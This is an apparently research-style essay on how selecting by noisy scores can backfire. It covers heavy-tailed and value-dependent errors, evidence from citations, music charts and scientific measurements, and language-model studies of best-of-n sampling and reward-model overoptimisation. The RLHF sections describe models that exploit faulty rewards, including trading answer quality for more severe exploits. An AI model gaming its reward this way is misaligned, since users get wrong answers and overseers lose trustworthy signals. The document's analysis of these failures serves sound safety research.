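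Independence fails in practice, according to the essay itself. More ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and are harder to evaluate, so V and X both vary more among them. But some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, for example when a computer can check a formal proof.

The contaminated model can absorb part of Kosoy's criticism if the contaminant stands for the circumstances in which the proxy fails. The probability of contamination then has to depend on the true value. Call it ε(v), let g be the density of true values, and let the contaminant be heavy-tailed enough that its density hardly changes over the range of realistic true values. At very high scores, the posterior density of v is then proportional to

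g(v) · ε(v)

This is the distribution of true values among contaminated candidates, and the expected-value curve tends to its mean:

E[V · ε(V)] / E[ε(V)]

Since the prior mean is 0, the numerator is the covariance between the true value and the probability of contamination. The limit is positive if better candidates are more likely to be contaminated and negative if worse ones are. In the district, where teachers' contributions have a standard deviation of 2 points, suppose the wrong answer key affects 1.5 per cent of above-average teachers and 0.5 per cent of the rest. With a heavy-tailed contaminant, the expected contribution at extreme scores is then 0.8 points above average. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.8 points below average, and the district would do better to pick a teacher at random than one with an extreme score.

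Chambers and Healy prove in *Updating Toward the Signal* that the expected true value always lies between the prior mean and the score if the true value and the noise are independent and both have symmetric densities with a single peak. Normal true values with independent contaminated normal noise meet these conditions, so a teacher with an above-average score never has a below-average expected true value, however far the curve falls.

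One of the paper's examples shows how dependence can break this guarantee. True values are spread evenly between −11 and 11. The noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1 for good candidates, those at or above average, and between −11 and 11 for poor ones, those below. A score of 1 can come from a good candidate with a true value between 0 and 2, or from a poor one with a true value between −10 and 0. A good candidate is more likely, by 11 to 5, but the poor ones average −5 and the good ones 1, so the expected true value is −7/8. At a score of 10, the expected true value is about 9.5, because the noise is rarely large enough to lift a poor candidate that high.

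Thomas Kwa constructed a case in which removing noise makes selection worse. True values are standard normal. The noise is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If every candidate's score had this noise, the expected true value at score s would be s/5, which grows without limit as s increases.

When measurements of the exceptional candidates are exact, a score s above 1 can arise in two ways. A candidate may have a true value of s, with a density proportional to exp(−s²/2), or an ordinary candidate may have been very lucky. The density of lucky candidates falls much more slowly, roughly as exp(−s²/8), so they soon outnumber the others as s increases. Expected true value peaks at 0.91 near a score of 1.7 and drops to 0.29 near 4. It then rises slowly but never exceeds 1.

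Kwa tentatively put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because the posterior density of the ordinary candidates contains the factor exp(s·v/4), which at very high scores gives more weight to those at the top of their range. His conclusion still holds, since the expected true value stays bounded even though the noise is unbiased and has a normal tail at every true value. When noise is independent, selection succeeds partly because the errors inflate the scores of exceptional candidates too. At a score of 10 in the independent version, the best guess is a true value of 2 and noise of 8. Without that noise, such a candidate would score only 2.

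Selection can do far more damage if extreme errors are most likely for the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the noise has mean 0 and the same variance at every value of the goal, but the thickness of its tail varies with that value. If the tail is thickest for extremely bad values, the average goal value of the selected items goes to minus infinity as selection gets stricter.

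*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In its main negative case, the goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls to 0, its lowest possible value. If the error had the same kind of tail but were independent of the goal, the expected goal would return to its mean of 1.

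For correlated normal variables, the same paper finds that the expected goal grows without limit, although the correlation between goal and measure within the selected group goes to 0. It calls this outcome benign. The result needs a covariance that isn't too negative. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the curve is again a straight line:

m(s) = s · (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c)

The slope of expected true value against score is negative when c, the covariance between the noise and the true value, is below −τ², where τ² is the variance of the true values. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values, this happens when their correlation is below −½. Every increase in the score then lowers the expected true value, even without a contaminant.

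### When people can see which measurements are noisy

The fall also requires the source of the noise to be hidden. In an earlier version of Neyman's example, the director of the research programme knows which trials are quiet and which are noisy, so she can use each group's own rising line.

Comparing raw scores between the groups is still misleading. An intervention that scores 4 in a quiet trial has an expected quality of 2, while one that scores 10 in a noisy trial has an expected quality of only 1. If the director promotes the ten interventions with the highest scores, nearly all will come from noisy trials, and their expected quality will average about 0.8. If she promotes the ten with the highest estimated quality, all will come from quiet trials, and the average will be about 1.9. In a variation, Neyman made the interventions in noisy trials better by one standard deviation on average.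 The most promising intervention from a quiet trial would still usually look better to the director than the most promising one from a noisy trial.

Neyman argues that a real trial's published sample size is not enough to supply its label, because it gives only a preliminary idea of the noise. Much of the rest comes from methodological choices and local circumstances that the published paper may not mention.

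A partial label moves the peak to a higher score but doesn't remove it. If a check catches nine in ten contaminated measurements and never flags a clean one, contamination among the candidates who pass drops from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. With τ = σ = 1 and k = 10, the peak moves from a score of 4.29 to 5.12, and the curve beyond it falls as steeply as before. More generally, if a clean measurement is L times as likely to pass the check as a contaminated one, passing divides the odds of contamination by L at every score, which has the same effect on the curve as a smaller mixture weight.

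A complete label also has to capture every important difference in the width of the noise. If the trials marked as noisy include some with a noise standard deviation of 3 and others with 10, expected true value can again fall as scores climb within that group.

### Training is not the same as picking high scores

Everything so far treats selection as conditioning, in which someone keeps the high-scoring candidates from a set that already exists. Training an AI system instead changes the process that generates the candidates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers fit a reward model to human ratings and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. The reward is the score, and the quality people want is the true value.

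To keep the new model close to the original one, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces an answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained one with probability P(x), the divergence is

Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Conditioning on the top share α of answers gives a distribution whose divergence from the original is ln(1/α), or 4.6 for the top 1 per cent. The answers that are kept have the same relative frequencies as before, but training can raise the probability of one kind of answer much more than another.

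With heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that training can exploit this freedom at almost no cost. Suppose it raises the probability of errors above some very large t to c/t. Since each such error adds at least t to the reward, the average reward rises by at least about c. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/P(X > t)]

For a power-law tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to 0 as t increases. For example, if errors exceed t with probability 1/t², setting c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward for a divergence of about 0.00015. Giving the heavy-tailed errors a mixture weight of only 1 per cent raises the divergence to just 0.0002 or so, so making these errors rare in the original model does little to prevent the problem. If the contaminant is instead normal with width 10, at the same mixture weight, and the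 core has width 1, adding 10 to the average error requires a divergence of at least about 2.4.

In the heavy-tailed case, only one answer in 100,000 is an exploit, and the others can be as good as before, so the average reward rises while the average true value stays the same. Unlike the corresponding theorem about cutoffs, this part of the theory doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true value.

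The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training with a fixed penalty, which could let true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about setups that cap the divergence. In their toy model, an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers and how often and how severely it exploits the reward. When the average reward is large and the divergence has reached its cap, the system gains most by giving up quality to make its exploits more severe. They also prove that the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that errors are independent and light-tailed and true values are unbounded.

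*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions two further differences. Gradient-based training inherently favours some solutions over others, and reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best of n does for the same amount of optimisation. Kosoy suggested a more realistic model in which the optimiser learns an approximation to the score and maximises that, so the difference between the approximation and the actual score is another source of error.

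Sampling more answers from a fixed model doesn't change the mixture weight, but training can change it, because a model that learns to trigger a faulty reward can do so in every answer. So developers can't use the optimal n for best-of-n sampling to decide when to stop training.

### Other noise that reverses the ranking

A fall in expected true value at high scores doesn't establish that the noise has a rare, wide component. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) proves that whenever true values vary within fixed limits, some noise distribution makes the expected true value lower at a higher score than at a lower one. That noise can be symmetric and have a single peak, so an ordinary-looking histogram of errors doesn't rule out such a reversal.

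Their reversal is stronger than a fall in the average. The candidate with the lower score is at least as likely to exceed any given level of true value, and more likely to exceed some of them. Heinsalu gives an explicit construction in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*. Let true values lie between 0 and 1, and let the noise x have density

1 − (2/3)·x for x between 0 and 1

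1/3 for x between 1 and 2

At a score of 2, the noise must have been between 1 and 2, where its density is flat. The score is then equally likely under every true value, so the posterior equals the prior. At a score of 1, the noise was between 0 and 1, where small errors are more likely than large ones, so the score raises the probability of high true values. If true values are spread evenly, the expected true value is 7/12 at a score of 1 and 1/2 at a score of 2. The noise has a positive average, but subtracting that average from every score would leave these expected values unchanged.

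One can split this density into a narrow triangle and a wide flat part, but any density that isn't concentrated on a single point can be split into components in some way. We can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the components have separate causes, because that depends on how the errors arise.

Heinsalu also shows that reversals can extend over a wide range of scores. Suppose true values have an upper limit b, and the logarithm of the noise density bends upward everywhere beyond some noise level x*. Then a higher score is always worse news above a score of b + x*. This stronger reversal doesn't occur with normal true values, which have no upper limit, and contaminated normal noise. Even where the average true value falls as scores rise, the candidate with the higher score has the better chance of an extremely high true value, though this chance may be tiny.

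A similar theorem holds for cutoffs. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) proves that for every bounded true value that isn't constant, some symmetric, independent noise makes a stricter cutoff select worse candidates on average. The proof uses a rare, large error. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 99 per cent of scores are exact. The other 1 per cent are too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. Candidates who score at least 0.9 have an average true value of 0.93. Raising the cutoff to 1 removes all the exact scores and leaves only those inflated by 1, so the average drops to 0.50, no better than choosing at random.

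However, their example of a journal editor does not rely on such extreme errors. Referees grade a paper correctly 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise they are two grades too high or too low. Of the papers, 40 per cent are B+, 10 per cent are A−, and the rest are worse. A paper receives an A− only if it is an A− paper and the referee grades it correctly. But four in five of the papers graded above A− are B+ papers that referees graded too high, because there are four times as many B+ papers as A− papers.

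Lagziel and Lehrer also find limits to the effect. If the noise is bounded, raising the cutoff can't lower the average as long as the cutoff is below the prior mean by more than the largest possible negative error. At higher cutoffs, the average can't fall by more than the full range of the noise. A district that sees contributions decline among its top scorers should therefore check whether any classes had the wrong answer key, though it may find that none did.

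## Evidence from people, markets and measurements

To find out whether the very highest scorers are worse than those just below them, a researcher needs some evidence about true value other than the score itself. A second score will do if its noise averages zero and is unrelated to the noise in the first. The noise in the second score then averages out, which leaves

E[S₂ | S₁ = s] = E[V | S₁ = s] = m(s)

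where S₁ and S₂ are the two scores. Plotting the average second score against the first therefore traces the expected-value curve, even if nobody knows any candidate's true value or the shape of the noise. Little of the evidence about people meets this standard. The evidence about scientific measurements is far more extensive, but it concerns only the noise.

### Success that feeds on itself

A song that gets early radio play reaches more listeners, some of whom request it again. Denrell and Liu (2012) model such rich-get-richer processes in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In their model, performance depends on a person's ability and on how strongly early success increases later success. Because the strength of this reinforcement varies more than ability does, the highest performers don't have the highest expected ability. Denrell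 explains that an extreme performance mainly indicates strong reinforcement.

Suppose half of all people succeed at a task 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent of the time. Everyone attempts ten tasks. For nine in ten people in each half, the attempts are independent. For the rest, the first result decides all the others, so they finish with either ten successes or none. The probability that someone belongs to the more skilled half is 69 per cent after six successes, 92 per cent after eight and 96 per cent after nine. It drops to 62 per cent after ten, because about 95 per cent of the people with ten successes only had to succeed at the first attempt.

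This is a mixture in the sense used so far, because a perfect record comes either from ten informative results or from one result counted ten times. But the luck is multiplied rather than added as a separate wide error.

If reinforcement is equally strong for everyone, the fall can move to the middle of the range. Researchers simulated ten academic papers competing for 1,000 citations. The probability that the next author cites paper i is proportional to

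exp(qᵢ + b·mᵢ)

where qᵢ is the paper's quality, between 0 and 1, mᵢ is its share of the citations so far, and b is the strength of reinforcement. With b = 2, papers with more citations are better on average throughout the range. With b = 3 the relationship flattens in the middle, and with b = 4 it dips there before rising again. At b = 4, a paper that already has half the citations attracts about 7.4 times as many new ones as an equally good paper with none. The largest possible difference in quality is worth only a factor of 2.7. A mediocre paper can therefore do well through early luck, but reaching the very top also takes quality. When the researchers let b vary widely, as Denrell and Liu had assumed, the fall moved back to the top.

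The same researchers built this simulation to explain a survey. They had asked academics which of two randomly chosen papers was better and compared the votes with citation counts. In management, 680 participants cast 6,254 votes, and in psychology, 943 participants cast 3,524. More highly cited papers generally won more votes, with correlations of 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology. But among management papers with roughly 250 to 400 citations, votes fell as citations rose. In psychology, votes hardly changed over that range.

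This is weak evidence for a dip. Each field had only 64 papers, most chosen because they were among the most cited in their journals, and participants may have voted for names they recognised. One researcher had recruited many participants through professional contacts. In a further comparison of ten papers, those with many citations but few votes were cited by a narrower set of authors and journals, which fits the idea that circles of colleagues amplify early luck. But the researchers designed the simulation after seeing the dip, and acknowledged that they could not rule out sampling problems.

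Income data provide a more direct test, because researchers can measure cognitive ability separately from earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues reported in 2023 that the highest earners have lower average cognitive ability than people who earn somewhat less. However, cognitive ability is only part of what makes someone good at a job. Inherited advantages could also produce the same pattern as reinforced luck, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the fall alone.

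Older work on careers found only that the curve flattens. In the 1970s, the organisation theorist James March studied school superintendents in Wisconsin and found that their chances of promotion or dismissal hardly depended on who they were. He attributed this to earlier rounds of selection, which had left a group of skilled people who differed little from one another. When true values vary this little (a small τ), even well-behaved noise gives a nearly flat curve.

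### Songs, forecasts and prices

A musician's next single comes close to the second score described above. Chengwei Liu analysed 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 averaged no better than about 40th to 45th place with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the highest predicted placing for their next single. Expected success therefore rises and then falls as the earlier peak gets higher, and the fall begins well before the top of the chart.

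The second score isn't fully independent of the first, because a big hit makes its performer famous. But fame should help the next single, so it would normally hide a fall rather than create one. The fall could also have other explanations. Some top hits may be novelty songs, which differ from the performer's other work in ways that have little to do with luck. The chart positions don't show whether reinforcement was unusually strong for a distinct group of acts or varied smoothly across acts.

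In a related case, correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people with poor judgement make more extreme predictions. Denrell and Fang (2010) show this with a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* and illustrate it with forecasts by Wall Street analysts.

Suppose one new product in 100 becomes a big hit. A careful analyst predicts success for 5 per cent of the hits and 0.1 per cent of the other products. A reckless one predicts success for 20 per cent of all products, chosen at random. If both types are equally common, four in five of the analysts who correctly predicted a particular hit are reckless. Yet when the careful analyst predicts a hit, she is right about a third of the time, while the reckless one is right 1 per cent of the time. An employer who looks only at one correctly predicted hit will usually hire a reckless analyst, but could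 easily tell the two types apart by also counting their failed predictions.

Cunningham gives two examples of similar reasoning. A lower price means better value until the product becomes suspiciously cheap, and as a biography piles up praise, readers eventually doubt the biographer. These are illustrations, with no data on how buyers or readers respond.

Cunningham also gives an example in which a larger effect is more believable. If women who took a certain drug have 5 per cent more babies with birth defects, the likely cause is that they differed from other women to begin with. If the increase is 500 per cent, the drug is probably responsible, because the error from existing differences between the groups has a thinner tail than the true effect and is rarely that large.

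Other results obtained under the same conditions can sometimes help show whether those conditions caused an extreme score. When Bob Beamon set a long jump record of 8.9 metres in 1968, critics pointed to the following wind, the fast runway and the thin air of Mexico City. Cunningham notes that Beamon's competitors, including the joint holders of the previous world record, had the same advantages but none came close to his distance. The shared conditions therefore can't have been the main cause. A district that suspects a class's tests were marked with the wrong answer key can likewise compare that class's scores with those of other classes whose papers went through the machine in the same batch.

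### How often careful measurements go wrong

To study the errors themselves, Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Every quantity had at least five independent measurements with stated uncertainties. For each pair of measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

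z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties accurate, z would exceed 5 in about six pairs out of ten million. The table gives the actual shares and the degrees of freedom of the Student's t distribution that fits each field best.

| Field | Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
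| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Physical constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| Normal errors | – | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically none | unlimited |

In the laboratory comparisons, disagreements beyond 5 are about 200,000 times as common as they would be if errors were normally distributed. Laboratories understate their ordinary uncertainty, but this explains little of the excess. The fitted core is about 1.6 times as wide as the stated uncertainties imply, and a normal distribution of that width would still put only 0.2 per cent of pairs beyond 5.

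These figures give a rough contamination rate. One bad measurement is usually enough to cause a large disagreement, so the rate per measurement is about half the rate per pair. If two measurements have equal uncertainties, a z of 5 means that they differ by about seven times the uncertainty of either. By this estimate, 1 to 6 per cent of measurements are wrong by roughly seven times their stated uncertainty or more. Mixture weights of 1 to 10 per cent are therefore realistic even for careful work.

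Some of the errors are blunders. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, the true value was about 31 becquerels per kilogram, and a laboratory reported 139,352 with an uncertainty of 0.82. Bailey points out that a glitch that flips one random digit of a long binary number produces errors whose density falls as 1/x, the tail that Sivia considered for noise of unlimited width.

Other errors survived years of expert scrutiny. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the uncertainty. It took eight years to find the cause, a mistaken assumption about one component of the apparatus. At the US standards institute, a ring that positioned samples slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of nuclear half-lives. Repeating a measurement on the same apparatus can't reveal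 this kind of error, just as Denrell and colleagues found that repeated selection can't reveal luck that never changes. Repeated measurements with a single instrument share most of their hidden errors, so they have lighter tails, with about 3 to 9 degrees of freedom.

### One wide component or many

Bailey studied disagreements between measurements, not the selection of high values, so his data do not show a rise and fall. Whether such noise would make expected true value fall depends on how heavy its tail is. Several earlier studies of nuclear and particle physics had reported exponential tails, which would only make expected true value level off, but all of them had left out some measurements. The largest had discarded the 20 per cent that contributed most to the disagreement. Even after these exclusions, the tails were heavier than exponential beyond a z of about 5.

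Bailey tried many other distributions and found that Student's t fitted by far the best. He also considered several explanations other than heavy-tailed errors:

- Old, careless work is not the cause, because in most fields the tails are just as heavy for measurements made since 2000.
- Preferential publication of striking results can distort a normal distribution, but producing a single false result beyond 5 would require researchers to suppress millions of studies.
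- Pressure to agree with earlier results would hide large errors. In physics, measurements published close together agree better than those published far apart, so the true tails are probably heavier than the observed ones.

A project that repeated 100 psychology studies gives similar results. Bailey could calculate z for 87 pairs of original and repeated results, and it exceeded 2 in 31 per cent of them and 5 in 2.3 per cent. He concludes that selective publication combined with Student's t errors could explain both rates, but that with normal errors it could not explain the disagreements beyond 5.

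Bailey doesn't report a separate test of Tukey's contaminated normal, but his figures allow a simple one. The table compares the disagreements in nuclear physics with two distributions. The first is Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.9, close to Bailey's fit. The second is a mixture in which 7.6 per cent of disagreements come from a normal contaminant with a standard deviation of 6.4, and the rest from a normal core with a standard deviation of 1.05. These parameters make the mixture match the observed shares above 1, 5 and 10.

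| z above | Observed | Student's t | Core and one wide normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The mixture produces too few disagreements of moderate size, even though it has three adjustable parameters and Student's t has only two. Real errors seem to range from slightly too wide to enormously too wide, with no gap between clean and contaminated ones. A third normal component would remove much of the discrepancy.

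With errors like these, the expected value of a normally distributed true value would eventually fall as the score rises. If τ and the scale of the core are both 1 and the noise has 2 degrees of freedom, a score of 10 corresponds to an expected true value of about 0.3. With normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1, it would be 5. This calculation assumes that the power law holds for errors as large as the score, but some quantities limit how large an error can be. A proportion, for instance, can't be wrong by more than 1.

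### Why checking leaves a heavy tail

Bailey suggests that the tails result from how scientists search for mistakes. They repeat a measurement under changed conditions and investigate if the results disagree. A hidden error that varies with those conditions can still go undetected if it is small each time. For a normal error of width t, the chance that it falls within a fixed tolerance is roughly proportional to 1/t when t is large. Each additional independent check multiplies the chance that the error goes undetected by a factor of about 1/t.

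If the widths of errors follow a power law before anyone checks, the widths of the errors that remain after checking follow a steeper one. The combined distribution of the remaining errors is close to Student's t, and each additional check adds one degree of freedom. Bailey's low estimates of the degrees of freedom imply that most measurements undergo only a few independent checks. Scientists may repeat a measurement many times, but the repetitions often share equipment, methods and people. Bailey supports the assumption that the original widths follow a power law by comparing errors with software faults, power failures and industrial accidents, whose sizes also follow power laws. The assumption is plausible but has less direct support than the measured tails.

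Under the earlier formula for Student's t noise, each extra check adds one degree of freedom, which raises the expected true value at an extreme score s by about τ²/s. More checks make a high score more trustworthy, but the expected true value still returns to the prior mean as s grows.

The lightest tail in Bailey's data, with about 10 degrees of freedom, comes from six leading national laboratories that compare physical standards such as length and mass. These laboratories share methods and regularly check each other's results. When they analyse chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, the tail is heavier, with about 2 degrees of freedom.

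## Evidence from language models

People often ask language models questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions and programming tasks with tests. Researchers can sample hundreds of answers to the same question, which lets them compare scores with correctness far into the upper tail.

### Picking the highest-scoring answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In best-of-n sampling, developers collect n answers to a question and show the user the one that scores highest, usually according to a reward model.

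Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this method on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They trained a second model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and kept the candidate it ranked highest. Accuracy rose significantly, but the verifier stopped helping once there were many candidates.

Reward models can misjudge unusual answers, and a large sample is more likely to contain some. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from a math word problem. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is therefore 100 pounds. One answer, written in neat numbered steps, takes half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and gets 50. Its reward model score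 was in the 99.8th percentile of all the answers scored.

In the score model, an answer like this has a low true value and a large positive error. If such answers are rare and the reward model scores most others accurately, they act as a contaminant. But they are wrong by definition, so the noise depends on the true value. Selecting by score can therefore do worse than picking at random.

### A right-or-wrong example

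Suppose each sampled answer is correct with probability c. With probability ε, it is wrong but scores higher than every correct answer. Otherwise, it is wrong and scores lower than every correct answer.

The top-scoring answer is correct if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no fooling answer. The chance of no fooling answer is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This includes the cases with no correct answer either, which have probability (1 − ε − c)ⁿ. Therefore

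P(correct pick) = (1 − ε)ⁿ − (1 − ε − c)ⁿ

When c is small and ε much smaller, the peak lies near

n ≈ ln(c/ε)/c

The table gives exact results for a question that the model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time.

| Fooling rate ε | Best n | Chance of a correct pick at the best n | Chance at n = 1,000 | n at which the chance has fallen to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 73% | below 0.01% | 69 |
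| 0.1% | 44 | 95% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 66 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If fooling answers become ten times rarer, the collapse happens at an n ten times larger, but the best n rises by only about 22. With normal true values, the best n grew almost in proportion to 1/ε. It grows much more slowly here because no answer is better than a correct one, and a sample of 44 already contains at least one correct answer 99 per cent of the time.

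The height of the peak depends mainly on the ratio of correct answers to fooling ones. For a harder question, with c = 1 per cent and ε = 0.1 per cent, the chance of a correct pick peaks at 72 per cent with 239 answers, about the same as in the first row of the table. If correct and fooling answers are equally common and both rare, the chance never exceeds about 25 per cent.

Test results usually average over many questions, so a curve that falls part of the way and then flattens may hide a complete failure on some of them. Suppose c is 10 per cent throughout, half the questions have a fooling rate of 1 per cent and the other half have no fooling answers. Average accuracy peaks at 83 per cent near n = 31, then declines towards 50 per cent as accuracy on the first half falls towards zero.

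### How reward changes with selection pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the decline systematically. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and they selected answers with proxy reward models that had learned to imitate it. They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected and the original answers, which for best of n is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward under best of n, measured from its starting level, follows

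R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

This is a parabola that rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The coefficients α and β vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Gold reward takes more divergence to peak and to decline under reinforcement learning than under best of n, but the relationship between gold and proxy rewards is similar under both methods. Larger language models gained less from selection, but their gold reward peaked at about the same divergence as that of smaller models.

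Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a newer law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy model learned from. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments, whether they used best of n or shifted the model's probabilities towards high-reward answers.

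Gao and colleagues' parabola falls much more gently than the right-or-wrong example. In that example, with ε = 0.1 per cent and c = 10 per cent, the chance of a correct pick peaks at 44 answers and falls back to its starting level of 10 per cent by about 2,300. Their parabola, if it also peaked at 44 answers, would return to its starting level only at about 200,000. A single fixed fooling rate therefore describes their results poorly. Either a wide range of fooling rates across questions or a proxy whose errors grow gradually would produce a gentle decline.

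### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among them. They tested this method on GSM8K, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
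|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K, a loss of this size could come from a fooling rate of roughly one in 5,000 on every question or from a much higher rate on one question in ten. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the reward model hurt accuracy even before the decline. When Yu and colleagues instead picked the answer that looked most like the model's typical answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy reached 22.9 per cent and was still 22.1 per cent with 512 answers.

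*Whether or Where?* reports two sets of experiments. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each question in MATH-500 and the GSM8K test set, and four reward models scored them. None of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically clear decline. On MATH-500, the 95 per cent intervals rule out a loss of more than about 3 percentage points between the peak and n = 256. If 0.1 per cent of the answers to every question had been wrong and had outranked all correct ones, accuracy would have dropped by about a fifth between n = 24 and n = 256. Such answers must therefore have been rarer than that, at least on most questions.

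Yu and colleagues also used one of these four reward models, a version of Skywork with a billion parameters, and in their experiments accuracy on GSM8K clearly rose and then fell. The reward model and the task were the same, so the difference must come from the answers or from the larger n.

The second set of experiments used a public collection with 32 answers per question from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored these answers on five tasks, for 65 combinations. In six of them, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average, and all six involved short Python programs. The next table shows some of the declines from both sets and one normal case for comparison. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent.

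| Task and reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Loss from the best n to the largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Tulu-3 8B | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points by n = 256, within the margin of error |
| The same, without the question | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points by n = 256 |
| Python, Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points by n = 32 |
| Python, Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points by n = 32 |
| Python, InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points by n = 32 |
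| Python, Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points by n = 32 |

In the second row, the researchers gave the reward model only the answer, placed where the user's question normally goes. When they put a placeholder there and moved the answer to its usual position, the best n was 96 and the decline was no longer statistically clear. The missing question was therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

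In the last three rows, accuracy falls from the second answer onwards. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this pattern immediate decline and distinguish it from steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Rare contamination of a good scorer would produce a rise followed by a fall. Immediate decline means that the scorer ranks answers badly in general.

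Similar selection errors occur in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grew, the selected candidates increasingly had overestimated scores.

### Checkers that only accept or reject

An automatic checker often gives no score. It runs a program's tests or compares a final number, and then accepts or rejects the answer. Suppose that it accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and that the developers pick one of the accepted answers at random. The chance of a correct pick is the chance that the checker accepts anything, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct:

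[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] · τc/a, where a = τc + f(1 − c)

As n grows, this chance rises to a ceiling of τc/a and stays there. With 10 per cent correct answers, all of which the checker accepts, and 0.1 per cent fooling answers, the chance is 98 per cent at n = 44 and 99 per cent at n = 1,000. With the same answers, the scorer in the right-or-wrong example drops to 37 per cent at n = 1,000, because it ranks fooling answers above correct ones. An accept-or-reject checker gives both the same verdict, so each correct answer is as likely to be chosen as each fooling one.

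*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that with n samples, the loss from the checker's false acceptances is at most n times their average rate. Small samples therefore perform as if there were no false acceptances, while large ones reach the ceiling. Rejecting correct answers mostly just slows the search. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise concludes that as the number of samples grows, it becomes more important for a checker to accept only correct answers and less important for it to find all of them.

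The ceiling is much lower for hard questions. With f = 1 per cent and τ = 1, about 8 per cent of accepted answers are wrong when the model solves the problem 10 per cent of the time, 50 per cent when it solves it 1 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when it solves it 0.1 per cent of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves more generally that when only about one answer in n passes, the passing answer is more likely to be a false positive as n grows. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found the same trend, and language models used as judges underestimated the number of errors.

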